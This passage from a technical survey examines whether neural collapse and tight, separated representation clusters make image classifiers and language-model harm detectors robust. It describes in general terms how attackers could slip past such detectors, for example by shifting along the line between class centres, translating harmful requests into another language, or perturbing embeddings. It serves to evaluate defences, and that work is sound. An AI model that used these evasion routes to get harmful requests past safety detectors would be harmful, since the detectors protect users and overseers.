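The value in NC2 follows from the centring. Subtracting μ_G removes the average, so the centred means always add up to zero. If each has length *r* and every pair forms the same angle θ, the squared length of their sum is:

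0 = *Cr*² + *C*(*C* − 1)*r*² cos θ

Solving for cos θ gives −1/(*C* − 1). The angle between any two classes is therefore 120 degrees for three classes and 96.4 degrees for ten. No arrangement can place every pair further apart than this.

### With two classes, the decision rests on one line

A harmful–benign classifier has two classes (*C* = 2), so the cosine between the centred means is −1 and they point in opposite directions. In the two-dimensional example, the harmful centre was (6, 2) and the benign centre was (2, 6), so their midpoint was (4, 4). Subtracting the midpoint gives (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which are opposite, although the cosine between the original centres was 0.60.

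Any two distinct points give the same result, whether or not a network has learned anything, so NC2 is trivially true for two balanced classes. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves more generally that whenever the centred means have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly −1/(*C* − 1), however they are arranged. Abrahao withdrew some of his earlier evidence for this reason. The evidence from Papyan and colleagues still holds because they also measured how much the cosines varied across pairs of classes, and this variation fell towards zero.

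NC4 has real consequences in the two-class case. A representation is nearer to μ₁ than to μ₂ exactly when

(μ₁ − μ₂)·(*h* − μ_G) > 0

In the example this becomes 4*x* − 4*y* > 0, which is one side of the diagonal boundary. In a model with 4,096-dimensional representations, the label would likewise depend only on the position along the line through the two centres. An attacker can change a harmful input's label by moving it far enough along that line, wherever it lies in the other 4,095 directions.

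The usual measure of NC1 has a related weakness. Papyan and colleagues divide the spread within classes by the spread between class means, using tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/*C*. Here Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around μ_G, the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse and tr adds up the diagonal entries. With two balanced classes, Σ_B contains only one direction, so the measure reduces to:

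(variance along the line) / (2 × squared distance from a centre to the midpoint)

For the four points in the example this is 0.5 / (2 × 8), or about 0.03. Now suppose the two harmful requests move to (106, 102) and (−94, −98). Their centre is still (6, 2), but they are 283 units apart. The measure falls to about 0.016, because they now differ only at right angles to the line. Someone relying on the lower score would think the clusters had tightened, when the harmful group has spread far apart. Measuring the distances within a harmful group directly is a better way to check whether it is compact.

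### The claim that collapse brings robustness

Papyan and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect robustness. They proved that if class means can have a length of at most 1 and random noise disturbs the representation, the evenly spaced arrangement gives the lowest possible error rate as the noise shrinks. But an attacker changes the image, and can choose the change deliberately. The proof doesn't cover the layers before the last one, which can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the representation.

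They also measured robustness directly. For each of the 21 combinations of network and image collection, they took 100 test images and used DeepFool, a method that estimates the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label. They divided the length of this change by the length of the image, treating both as vectors, and averaged the results. Between the first epoch (one pass through the training data) with no training errors and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. Since the mean is almost ten times the median, a few combinations must account for most of the average gain. In a typical case, the change needed to fool the network grew by about 2.5% of the image's length.

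This is weak evidence that collapse itself causes robustness. The networks kept training throughout the period, so their earlier layers changed along with their clusters. Papyan and colleagues did not compare them with networks that trained equally long without collapsing. DeepFool also only estimates the smallest change to an input that fools a network, and a stronger attack might find a smaller one.

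### Attacked images land in the wrong cluster

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the clusters by attacking them. They trained VGG and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained on the CIFAR datasets for 400 epochs, long enough for standard networks to collapse. In the main experiments, the attacker could change each colour value in an image by at most 8 out of 255, which people can hardly see.

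On the standard networks, the attack succeeded on every training image. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true labels, the classes were neither tight nor evenly spaced. By contrast, random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the clusters.

The pattern partly returned when Su and colleagues grouped the same images by the labels that the network now gave them. For example, the mean of the images wrongly labelled "cat" pointed in almost the same direction as the mean of the real cat images. They call this "cluster leaping", and confirmed it with attacks that pushed every class towards a chosen wrong class, which also succeeded every time. The attacked images therefore ended up roughly where images of the wrong class belong, rather than in the empty space between clusters.

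The match was closer in direction than in position. The means of the attacked groups had uneven lengths, and the images within each group were more scattered than clean images. A detector that also checked an input's distance from its cluster might catch some of the attacked images. But these attacks aimed only to change the label, and the check would be weaker against an attacker who knew about it.

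These results are consistent with the gains Papyan and colleagues measured. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 moves the image by roughly 12% of its length after the usual standardisation, several times the median gain of 2.5%. Collapse may well have added some robustness and still left the networks defenceless against this attack.

#### Robust networks collapse too, but not all of them

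The networks that Su and colleagues adversarially trained also showed neural collapse. Clean and attacked training images each formed a set of clusters, and by the end of training the two sets had the same centres. The attacked images were somewhat more spread out but stayed with their true class. A classifier that picked the nearest centre was also robust.

Networks trained with another method, TRADES, did not collapse. The TRADES loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on the KL divergence between the network's predictions for a clean image and for an attacked version of it. Both parts of the loss fell close to zero, yet the classes were about ten times as spread out, by the NC1 measure, as in networks from adversarial training.

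Together with the measurements by Papyan and colleagues, this gives an example of every combination:

| | More robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Adversarial training | Standard training, continued past zero error |
| Not collapsed | TRADES | Standard training, stopped at zero error |

Collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. If a standard network and an adversarially trained one both show collapse on clean inputs, that doesn't reveal which would withstand an attack. Finding out requires checking where attacked inputs land. Likewise, a plot of neatly separated harmful and benign prompts doesn't show whether harmful prompts would stay separate under attack.

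*CCAR* (2026) concludes, more constructively, that the type of collapse matters. It argues that the usual evenly spaced arrangement spreads information about every class across all dimensions, and proposes a block-diagonal arrangement that keeps information about different classes in separate groups of dimensions. The regions left nearly empty are supposed to absorb an attacker's changes. This fits the finding that ordinary collapse is not protective, though the goal is now more specific than tight, distant clusters.

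Even the robust networks did much worse on new images. Their accuracy on attacked test images was below 40%, and their representations of those images no longer formed the regular pattern. Standard networks also failed to collapse fully on clean test images. NC1 describes the training examples, but a defence has to work on inputs its developers have never seen.

#### Early layers hold up better

In the standard networks, attacked images clustered about as well as clean ones in the early layers, but less well in later layers. Su and colleagues built nearest-centre classifiers from the early layers. These classifiers labelled about 40% of attacked images correctly in both the training and test sets, while the full network got almost none right.

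The attacks targeted the network's final output, and no one tried to fool the early-layer classifiers. The 40% is therefore evidence about an attacker who doesn't know which layer the defence uses. It could be much lower in an adaptive attack, so it isn't a strong reason to attach a harm detector to an early layer.

### Collapsed clusters still contain detail

The triplet defence pulls harmful representations together partly to remove the details that the model would need for a useful answer. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) give a reason to doubt that a tight cluster removes those details. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for instance, shared one label. They trained a ResNet18 on these labels until its representations collapsed into five clusters.

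Each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes and were still visible after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues split each cluster in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. It identified the original classes of test images with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels from the start.

"Harmful" is a similarly coarse label, covering poisons, fraud, malware and much else. The representations of harmful requests may be very close together relative to their distance from benign text, yet still differ enough to tell the requests apart. In principle, later layers could amplify those small differences and recover enough detail for an answer. The experiment doesn't show that language models do this, but it does make low spread poor evidence that the information is gone. A better test would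 be to train a probe to identify each request's topic from the supposedly collapsed representations.

### Collapse and unfamiliar classes

Making a class compact leaves more of the representation space empty, which should make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. It may also discard features that would help with classes the developers did not anticipate. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found evidence for both effects in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*.

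One study compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four collections of images from other classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better at recognising that an image belonged to none of the known classes (correlation 0.77), but worse as a basis for learning the new classes (correlation −0.60).

Harun and colleagues then built networks with an encoder followed by a projector. An extra loss term kept the encoder's representations spread out, while the projector's fixed weights encouraged collapse. The table gives averages over eight collections of unfamiliar images. Lower NC1 values mean stronger collapse.

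| Network and part | NC1 | Unfamiliar images accepted as familiar | Error when learning new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.175 | 87.62% | 41.85% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.393 | 65.10% | 66.36% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.762 | 86.17% | 47.72% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.341 | 69.70% | 63.08% |
| ViT-T, encoder | 5.769 | 90.89% | 52.63% |
| ViT-T, projector | 2.748 | 83.16% | 63.53% |

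The middle error column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. In all three networks, the more collapsed part did better at detection and worse at learning new classes. The two parts also differ in depth and design, so collapse may not explain the whole gap. In a closer comparison that changed only the VGG17 projector, replacing a trainable projector with the fixed one lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393 and the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 74.0% to 65.1%. This supports the idea that compactness helps detection, though even the lower error rate is poor.

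Researchers disagree about whether neural collapse improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes particularly severe dimensional collapse, in which representations use only a few directions, in models trained on images from a single domain. It also cites a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues as showing that representations close to neural collapse make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate. Harun and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that inducing collapse makes such inputs easier to separate. Whether collapse helps or hurts probably depends on the data and on how training produces it.

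Neither of these abilities is quite what a defence against harmful inputs needs. Flagging everything unfamiliar would catch new attacks, but also many innocent but unusual requests. The tests of learning new classes gave the classifier labelled examples, much as a developer would have when updating a detector after discovering a new kind of misuse. Clustering is supposed to catch a new kind of misuse without such examples. The results do suggest, however, that if a defence compresses away features that seemed irrelevant, developers may find it harder to build the next detector on the same representations.

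### How far the analogy reaches into language models

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse: there are few enough classes for the available dimensions, the classes are equally common, near-identical representations share a label, and training continues past zero error. Ordinary language modelling meets none of them, because each possible next token is a class. The 230 small models they trained on children's stories had 29,233 classes. Over half of the stories began with "Once upon a time", but a comma followed only three-quarters of the time, so the same context had several correct labels.

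The models still moved part of the way towards collapse as they grew and trained for longer, and those that moved further tended to predict new text better. This link remained when Wu and Papyan varied only the random seed. But these clusters group contexts by their next word, such as "the", which has little to do with whether a request is dangerous.

A harmful–benign defence comes closer to meeting the conditions. It has only two classes, and developers can train on equal numbers of examples from each. Borderline requests still violate the condition on labels, since two nearly identical questions about a toxin may deserve different treatment. Neural collapse also appears most clearly in the last layer of a network trained from scratch for hundreds of epochs, whereas the defences in the previous section only briefly fine-tuned an existing model, often acting on its middle layers.

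The balance between classes can affect whether tight clusters are also separate. Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Classes*, trained image networks with a contrastive loss that pulls members of each class together and pushes the classes apart. When the classes were equal in size, a linear classifier on the resulting representations was over 90% accurate. When the rarer class made up 5% or 1% of the images, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, barely better than guessing. Nearly all the images from both classes had gathered in one small region. Measures of compactness within each class didn't reveal this lack of separation, because both classes were compact.

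Mildenberger and colleagues propose two remedies, one of which resembles the one-sided compression in language-model defences. It pulls together the members of the rare class, but for the common class it pulls together only altered copies of the same image and leaves different images apart. The two remedies raised accuracy by up to 35% over the original loss. This gives some support for compressing only the harmful class, though the gains were in ordinary accuracy, not resistance to attack.

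There is also a theoretical reason why the benign class can't collapse. Abrahao measured the representations of 14 language models and found that, in all but one, 79–91% of the variation lay between contexts with the same next token. Differences between ten broad categories of token accounted for only 4–12%. He argues that the large remainder is stored information about the context, not unfinished collapse. For a category with two possible next tokens, he proved a minimum amount of spread:

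*D* ≥ 16*q*(1 − *q*)*I* / *R*²

*D* is the average squared distance of the representations from their mean, and *q* is the average probability that the model gives to the first token. *I* is the mutual information between context and token, which measures how much the context determines the model's choice. *R* is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors. If the context fully determines the token and each token is correct half the time, *I* is 0.69 and *D* must be at least 2.8/*R*². The minimum is 0 when the context makes no difference, because *I* is then 0. Abrahao tested a more direct form of the inequality on 286 pairs of tokens in four models. It held for every pair, but the typical spread was 21 times the minimum, so the bound is loose.

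The proof covers pairs of tokens, not whole classes of requests, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to benign requests, which need different answers. If the model gives every harmful request the same refusal, no such minimum applies and the harmful class can shrink much further. But if its refusals name the subject or suggest a safer alternative, they depend on the request, so the model has to keep some of the detail that a perfectly tight cluster would remove.

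## Does a wide gap between clusters protect against small input changes?

For a linear classifier, it does. Such a classifier gives an input *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b*, with weights *w* and a constant *b*, and the sign of the score decides the label. The shortest change that flips the label moves *x* straight towards the decision boundary, and its length is:

|*w*·*x* + *b*| / |*w*|

In the two-dimensional example from earlier sections, the nearest-centre detector's boundary was the diagonal, so its score is the first coordinate minus the second. The harmful point (6, 1) scores 5. Dividing this by the length of *w* = (1, −1), which is √2, gives a distance of about 3.5 units from the boundary. If these coordinates were the input itself, an attacker would have to change them by at least that much to reach the boundary. Moving the harmful cluster another unit away from the boundary would add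 one unit to this minimum.

Attackers edit the prompt, and the network then computes a representation from it, so two distances matter. The *representation margin* is the distance from an input's representation to the decision boundary. The *input margin* is the smallest change to the input that moves its representation across that boundary. Clustering losses are meant to widen the representation margin, but the input margin determines how much an attacker has to change the prompt.

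### How a network can cancel the gap

The two margins are linked by the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance between inputs into a distance between representations. If φ(*x*) is the representation of *x* and *L* is the Lipschitz constant, then for every pair of inputs:

|φ(*x*) − φ(*x′*)| ≤ *L* |*x* − *x′*|

Suppose φ(*x*) has a representation margin of *m* and *x′* is an altered input on the other side of the boundary. Their representations must be at least *m* apart, so *m* ≤ *L*|*x* − *x′*|. Dividing by *L* gives:

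input margin ≥ representation margin / *L*

If the representation margin is 1 and *L* is 5, no input change smaller than 0.2 can flip the label. If training then widens the margin to 10 but raises *L* to 500, the guarantee falls from 0.2 to 0.02, even though the representations are ten times further from the boundary.

Multiplying every representation by 10 would multiply both the margin and *L* by 10 and leave the guarantee unchanged. A large distance between clusters is therefore weak evidence of robustness by itself. This applies to the triplet defence's margins of 500 and 1,500, and to the long vectors that circuit breakers and RepBend tend to produce.

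Training can raise *L* when inputs from different classes lie close together. If a harmful and a benign input are 0.5 units apart and training places their representations 100 units apart, *L* must be at least 200. None of the clustering losses described earlier directly limits *L*.

The bound gives only a minimum for the input margin, though. *L* is the most the network stretches distances anywhere, and the network may stretch them much less around a particular input. In the example, the true input margin could have grown while the guarantee shrank. So a high Lipschitz constant means the wide gap is no longer good evidence that the model is hard to attack, but it doesn't show that the model is easy to attack.

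*L* is also difficult to measure. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, *z*) for an input *z*. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. They estimate it from the steepest slope at the training examples. This estimate can miss steeper slopes elsewhere, so dividing a margin by it may overstate the protection.

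A local estimate of the distance to the boundary divides the difference between two class scores by the slope of that difference at the input. This assumes the slope stays constant between the input and the boundary. Chuang and colleagues use a version of this estimate to predict accuracy on new data, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker, who can look for a direction in which the slope increases.

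### Text changes in whole tokens

The smallest edit to a sentence replaces, inserts or deletes one token, so the bound has to be applied to the vectors that encode the tokens. If the vectors for any two tokens are at least 1 unit apart, neither a guarantee of 0.2 nor one of 0.02 covers any edit. The tenfold loss in the example then makes no difference to a guarantee about typed prompts.

To be useful, a guarantee would have to cover much larger changes. If two token vectors can be up to 2 units apart, replacing three tokens can move the input by √(3 × 2²), or about 3.5 units. Inserting a word near the start can move it much further, because every later token shifts by one position.

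Attackers who can only type text can't make the tiny adjustments that fool image classifiers, so a language model with a huge Lipschitz constant might still be hard for them to attack. But they have no reason to keep their edits small. Translating a harmful request into another language replaces nearly every token and leaves the request just as harmful. A defence has to recognise the translated request, and a guarantee about small changes doesn't help with that.

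Someone who asks how to kill a process on a computer needs an ordinary answer, but replacing "process" with "person" makes the question dangerous. The model should represent these two prompts very differently even though they differ by only one word, so developers wouldn't want a low Lipschitz constant everywhere.

Embedding attacks aren't limited to whole tokens, so the bound applies to them much as it does to attacks on image classifiers.

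### What tight, separate clusters do promise

Compactness and separation have good theoretical support, but it concerns accuracy on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Chuang and colleagues measure compactness with *k*-variance. For each class, they draw two independent sets of *k* inputs and pair each representation in one set with one in the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The *k*-variance is the average of this distance over many draws. If one set contains (6, 1) and (6, 3) and the other contains (6, 2) and (6, 3), the best pairing has distances of 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

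When *k* is large, this measure can be small even for a class that consists of several tight groups. Suppose half of a class lies at 0 on a line and half at 100. With *k* = 1, the average distance is 50, because the two points fall in different groups half the time. With *k* = 100, each set has about 50 points in each group, so nearly every point has a partner in its own group and the average drops to about 5.6.

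For a given map from inputs to representations, Chuang and colleagues prove that the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *n* training examples:

error on new inputs ≤ *E* + (Λ/γ) × *V* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

The score margin of an input is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. *E* is the share of training examples whose score margin is at most γ, a threshold fixed in advance. *V* is the *k*-variance of a class, where *k* is the number of training examples in that class. Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the score margin as a function of the representation. The middle term is an average over the classes.

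Suppose 2% of 10,000 training examples have a score margin of at most 2, Λ is 1, *V* is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The bound is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.012, so at most about 8.2% of new inputs would get the wrong label. Tighter clusters lower the middle term, and better separation allows a larger γ.

Chuang and colleagues also found these quantities useful in practice. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and one with random labels. Both labelled every training image correctly, but on new images the first had an error rate of 12.9% and the second 89.7%. Ordinary score margins hardly distinguished the two networks, but dividing the margins by *k*-variance made the difference clear. These normalised margins also predicted generalisation better than earlier margin measures in six of a benchmark's eight groups of networks. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal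 Transport* (2026) extends the approach to networks that process graphs, and its bound also depends on compactness and separation.

The bound applies to inputs drawn at random, so it doesn't cover attacks. If a detector misses one harmful request in a thousand, someone sending random requests will rarely get one through, but an attacker can search for the ones it misses. The attacker can also choose inputs that the original distribution would almost never produce.

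The bound also contains Λ, which describes how sharply the classifier's scores respond to a change in the representation. It does not contain *L*, which describes how sharply the representation responds to a change in the input. Chuang and colleagues prove that if every example has a score margin of at least γ, classes whose representations lie close together require a classifier with a high Lipschitz constant. Separating the classes allows a lower constant, but the layers below the classifier may then have to respond more sharply to the input. In that case, the separation would improve the bound on ordinary errors without making the whole system less sensitive to its input.

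#### A bound on cluster radius in X-Boundary

*X-Boundary* applies this theory to a language-model defence. Its proposition states that if representations lie inside *n* balls of radius at most Δ, their *k*-variance is below 48Δ for every *k* up to *n*/(2Δ)². The paper argues from this that tighter clusters speed up training, so even a correct version of the proposition would not guarantee protection against attack.

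The proof reverses an inequality in its last step, and the proposition is false as stated. A counterexample is two balls of radius 0.001 whose centres are 1 unit apart, with half of the representations in each. The proposition implies that the *k*-variance is below 0.048 for every *k* up to 500,000, but for *k* = 1 the *k*-variance is about 0.5, because half of all pairs fall in different balls.

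With the extra separation term, training reached a chosen loss 26.47% sooner on Llama 3 8B and 18.29% sooner on Qwen2.5 7B, and this measured speed-up doesn't depend on the proof.

### Well-separated inputs and a fragile network

A network can be accurate on new inputs and easy to attack even when the inputs themselves form tight, distant clusters. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove this for ReLU networks with two layers. The network's output is:

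*f*(*x*) = sum over neurons *j* of *v*_j max(0, *w*_j·*x* + *b*_j)

The sign of the output is the label. The inputs have *d* dimensions and form *k* clusters, each with a single label. Every cluster mean has length √*d*, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ, at most 1, scatters the inputs around it in each dimension. If *p* is the largest absolute value of the dot product between two different means, Frei and colleagues assume that:

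*k*(*p* + 4σ√*d* ln *d* + 1) ≤ (*d* − 4σ√*d* ln *d* + 1) / 10

The clusters must be few relative to the number of dimensions, *d*, and their means must be nearly perpendicular when there are many clusters. The distance between clusters is then of order √*d*, so no classifier can be robust to input changes much larger than that.

Frei and colleagues prove two contrasting results for large *d*:

- Theorem 4.1: some two-layer network labels nearly every input correctly, and flipping its answer takes a change longer than √*d*/8.
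- Theorem 4.2: in the networks that training converges to, a change of order √(*d*/(*c*²*k*)) flips the label of nearly every new input. Here *c* is a lower limit on each class's share of the clusters.

The robust network's guarantee doesn't depend on the number of clusters, *k*, while the trained network becomes more fragile as *k* grows. Frei and colleagues also prove that the trained network labels nearly all unaltered new inputs correctly if it is trained on at least *k* ln²(*d*) examples. A network can therefore be highly accurate on new samples and still have a small input margin.

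#### A hundred clusters in 10,000 dimensions

Let *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 100, with 50 positive and 50 negative clusters. The cluster means are perpendicular and have length 100, so any two are 141 units apart. There is no noise, so every cluster is a single point.

One way to classify these inputs is to average over the clusters. Let *y*_j be 1 for a positive cluster and −1 for a negative one, and let μ_j be the cluster's mean. The score is:

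(sum over clusters *j* of *y*_j μ_j·*x*) / 10,000

The score at each positive mean is 1. An attacker can move a positive input by 1 unit along each of the 100 cluster directions, away from the positive means and towards the negative ones. Each step lowers the score by 0.01, so all 100 bring it to 0. Because the steps are perpendicular, the combined move is only √100 = 10 units long. Moving any further in that direction flips the label, although the input is still 140 units from the nearest negative cluster.

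The robust network has one neuron for each cluster, which outputs max(0, 4μ_j·*x*/10,000 − 2). Each neuron outputs 2 at its own cluster's mean and 0 at every other mean. The same 10-unit attack lowers the active neuron's output from 2 to 1.96. It activates no other neurons because it moves the input only 1 unit in each opposing neuron's direction, and activating one takes 50 units. Lowering the active neuron's output to 0 takes another 50 units in a perpendicular direction. The network therefore gives the opposite label only after a change of more than √(50² + 50²), or about 70.7 units.

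A nearest-centre rule that stores all 100 means also flips at about 70.7, halfway between two clusters. But the simple detector from the first section stores only one average per class. Those two averages are just 20 units apart, and the detector has the same boundary as the averaged score.

| Rule | Change needed to flip the label |
|---|---|
| Averaged linear score | 10 |
| Nearest of two class averages | 10 |
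| Nearest of 100 cluster means | 70.7 |
| One neuron per cluster | 70.7 |

All four rules label every cluster correctly, so neither their accuracy nor the distances between clusters would reveal the difference.

The example also supports compressing a class. If the positive class had a single cluster and the negative class had the other 99, the rule with two class averages would flip at about 50 instead of 10. Drawing all harmful inputs into one group could therefore help a simple detector considerably. If the clusters are in representation space, however, this widens the margin only in that space.

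#### Why training prefers the average

Frei and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once gradient flow fits all the training data, it moves towards solutions of a margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier with no constant term, this is the same as making the input margin as large as possible, because every training example is at least 1/|*w*| from the boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this no longer holds for networks, where small weights and a large input margin can conflict.

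In the worked example, a preference for small weights strongly favours the fragile network over the robust one. The fragile network can implement the averaging approach with two neurons, one responding to all the positive clusters and the other to all the negative ones. It can give every cluster a score of 1 on the correct side with a sum of squared weights of about 0.28. The robust network needs 100 neurons with thresholds, and its sum of squared weights is still about 200 after its output is scaled down to 1.

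Training converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, though it may not find the smallest possible weights. Frei and colleagues prove that the network is fragile at every such point. Under these conditions, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Together, the positive neurons have large components along all the positive clusters, and the negative neurons along all the negative ones. The output on a typical input is bounded, while a move of length *s* along the combined direction changes it by at least a constant times *s*√(*c*²*k*/*d*). A move of order √(*d*/(*c*²*k*)) is therefore enough to flip the sign. In the worked example, this expression equals 20, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it, so the figure of 10 is exact only for the averaged rule.

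The same change, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on nearly all inputs and on every network that this training can converge to, so an attacker who knows roughly where the clusters lie doesn't need the weights. Making the network wider doesn't help.

Vardi and colleagues proved an earlier version of this result for individual training points that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each point is in effect a cluster with no width, so even perfectly compact clusters were not protected. The proof covers only the training points and requires fewer points than dimensions, unless only a limited number lie exactly on the margin. But in their experiments, the same change flipped the classification of almost all the examples even when the dataset was much larger than that limit.

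#### Clusters of inputs are not clusters of representations

These theorems are about two-layer networks and clusters in input space. A representation-shaping defence creates clusters inside a much deeper network, and the theorems don't cover how that network responds to a change in the prompt.

They are more relevant to a small two-layer probe that takes a language model's representations as its inputs. If those representations formed many nearly perpendicular clusters, the probe's boundary could pass close to all of them despite the wide gaps between them. Real representations probably meet this condition only loosely, since different kinds of harmful request tend to share a direction. If the boundary did pass close to the clusters, an even smaller change to the model's input could be enough to cross it, because the model can amplify input changes.

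### A different activation function

In reply to Frei and colleagues, Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the fragility comes partly from the ReLU unit. They replace max(0, *w*·*x*) with:

max(0, *w*·*x*)^*p* / |*w*|^(*p* − 1)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, the new unit's output is the ordinary one multiplied by cos(*w*, *x*)^(*p* − 1), so neurons respond weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from *w*. At an angle of 60 degrees, *p* = 3 reduces the output to a quarter of the ordinary ReLU's. In the 10-unit attack above, the altered input has a cosine of about 0.01 with each opposing cluster, so *p* = 3 would multiply the outputs of those clusters' neurons by about 0.0001, and the many small effects would no longer add up to a wrong answer.

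Min and Vidal analyse *K* perpendicular clusters whose means have length 1. They prove that a classifier built on class averages fails when input changes exceed about 1/√*K*. A classifier with one of the new units for each cluster, and *p* of at least 2, withstands changes up to about √2/2. For 100 clusters with means of length 100, these limits are again 10 and 70.7.

These proofs cover classifiers that Min and Vidal constructed by hand. They conjectured that training leads to the averaged classifier with *p* = 1 and to the robust one with *p* of at least 3, and supported this with experiments on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a later paper on training with clusters of this kind, *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*.

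Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Higher values of *p* made the networks more robust, although the neurons didn't learn the individual digits. The hidden representations also spread over more directions, and Min and Vidal suspect that this weaker collapse explains the gain in robustness. If they are right, compressing representations could sometimes reduce robustness, though one simple image task is limited evidence.

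### Finer labels

Changing the labels given to a detector is easier than changing the activation function of an existing language model, which would probably require extensive retraining. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) examine whether changing the labels can stop a network from averaging over clusters.

When a two-layer ReLU network is trained with only two class labels, gradient descent provably makes each neuron's weights approximate the sum of the cluster means in one class. This result confirms the *p* = 1 part of Min and Vidal's conjecture in a slightly different setting. Changes of order √(*d*/*k*) then flip the network's classification of nearly every input. If each training input is instead labeled with its cluster, the neurons learn separate clusters. Adding up the predicted cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class detector that withstands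 changes of order √*d*, which is the best possible order.

The proofs require very restrictive conditions. The number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as *k*¹⁰, where *k* is the number of clusters, so 100 clusters would require on the order of 10²⁰ dimensions. Li and colleagues chose these conditions to make the calculations manageable and acknowledge that they may be stricter than necessary.

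Experiments on ordinary images gave similar results. Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using either all ten labels or two broad ones. They combined the ten-label networks' scores into the same two classes and attacked both kinds of network. As the attacks were allowed to make larger changes to the images, the networks trained on ten labels stayed more accurate than those trained on two, on both datasets.

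They also trained a small two-layer classifier on representations from a pretrained CIFAR-10 network, a setup closer to how a harm detector is applied to a language model. With two labels, the neurons again learned class averages, and with ten labels they learned the separate classes. This test compared weight directions, so it supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show how much robustness such a detector would gain.

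A detector trained only on the label "harmful" might similarly average over poisons, fraud and malware. Labelling the kind of harm could help, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will keep the kinds apart. Li and colleagues construct a network in which each neuron's weights are the sum of one cluster's mean and all the means in its class. This network identifies every cluster almost perfectly, yet a change of order √(*d*/*k*) still flips its two-class answer. In the example with 100 clusters, about 20 units would be enough. The robustness in their theorem depends on both the finer labels and gradient descent from very small initial weights, so a developer would still have to attack the finished detector to find out which solution it had learned.

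## Did clustering protect image classifiers and image embeddings?

In 2019, two teams trained image classifiers to form compact, widely separated classes, and reported that these networks resisted attacks far better than ordinary ones. Within about a year, other researchers used more thorough attacks to cut the accuracy of both teams' networks to almost zero. A third team applied a triplet loss to images that an attack had already altered, and reported a smaller gain in robustness, most of which survived a retest. These are the closest precedents for clustering harmful inputs in a language model, because the losses are similar.

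The usual score in this field is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one within a set limit. A stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. The classifier results below use CIFAR-10. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8/255, the same barely visible change as in the neural collapse experiments.

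### Losses that pull classes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed the fragility of image classifiers mainly on geometry. They argued that different classes lie so close together in representation space that a tiny change to an image can carry it from one to another. Their remedy, the prototype conformity loss, gives each class *c* a prototype *w*_c, a point that moves during training. For an image of class *y* with representation *h*, the loss is:

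|*h* − *w*_y| − average over the other classes *c* of (|*h* − *w*_c| + |*w*_y − *w*_c|)

The first term pulls the image towards its own prototype. The rest pushes it away from the other prototypes and pushes the prototypes apart. Mustafa and colleagues added this loss to the ordinary classification loss at several layers of the network.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the prototypes are the two centres, (6, 2) and (2, 6). The harmful point (6, 1) has a loss of 1 − (6.4 + 5.7), or about −11.1. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 lowers the loss to about −111. Like RepBend's loss, this one has no margin beyond which it stops pushing representations apart, so training can lower it by increasing their scale, which does not widen the input margin.

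Mustafa and colleagues backed the idea with a proposition. Let λ be the furthest that an allowed change to an image can move its representation. The proposition guarantees robustness if samples from different classes are always more than 2λ apart. The reasoning is sound for a rule that copies the label of the nearest known sample, because an altered image stays within λ of its original and therefore more than λ from every sample of another class.

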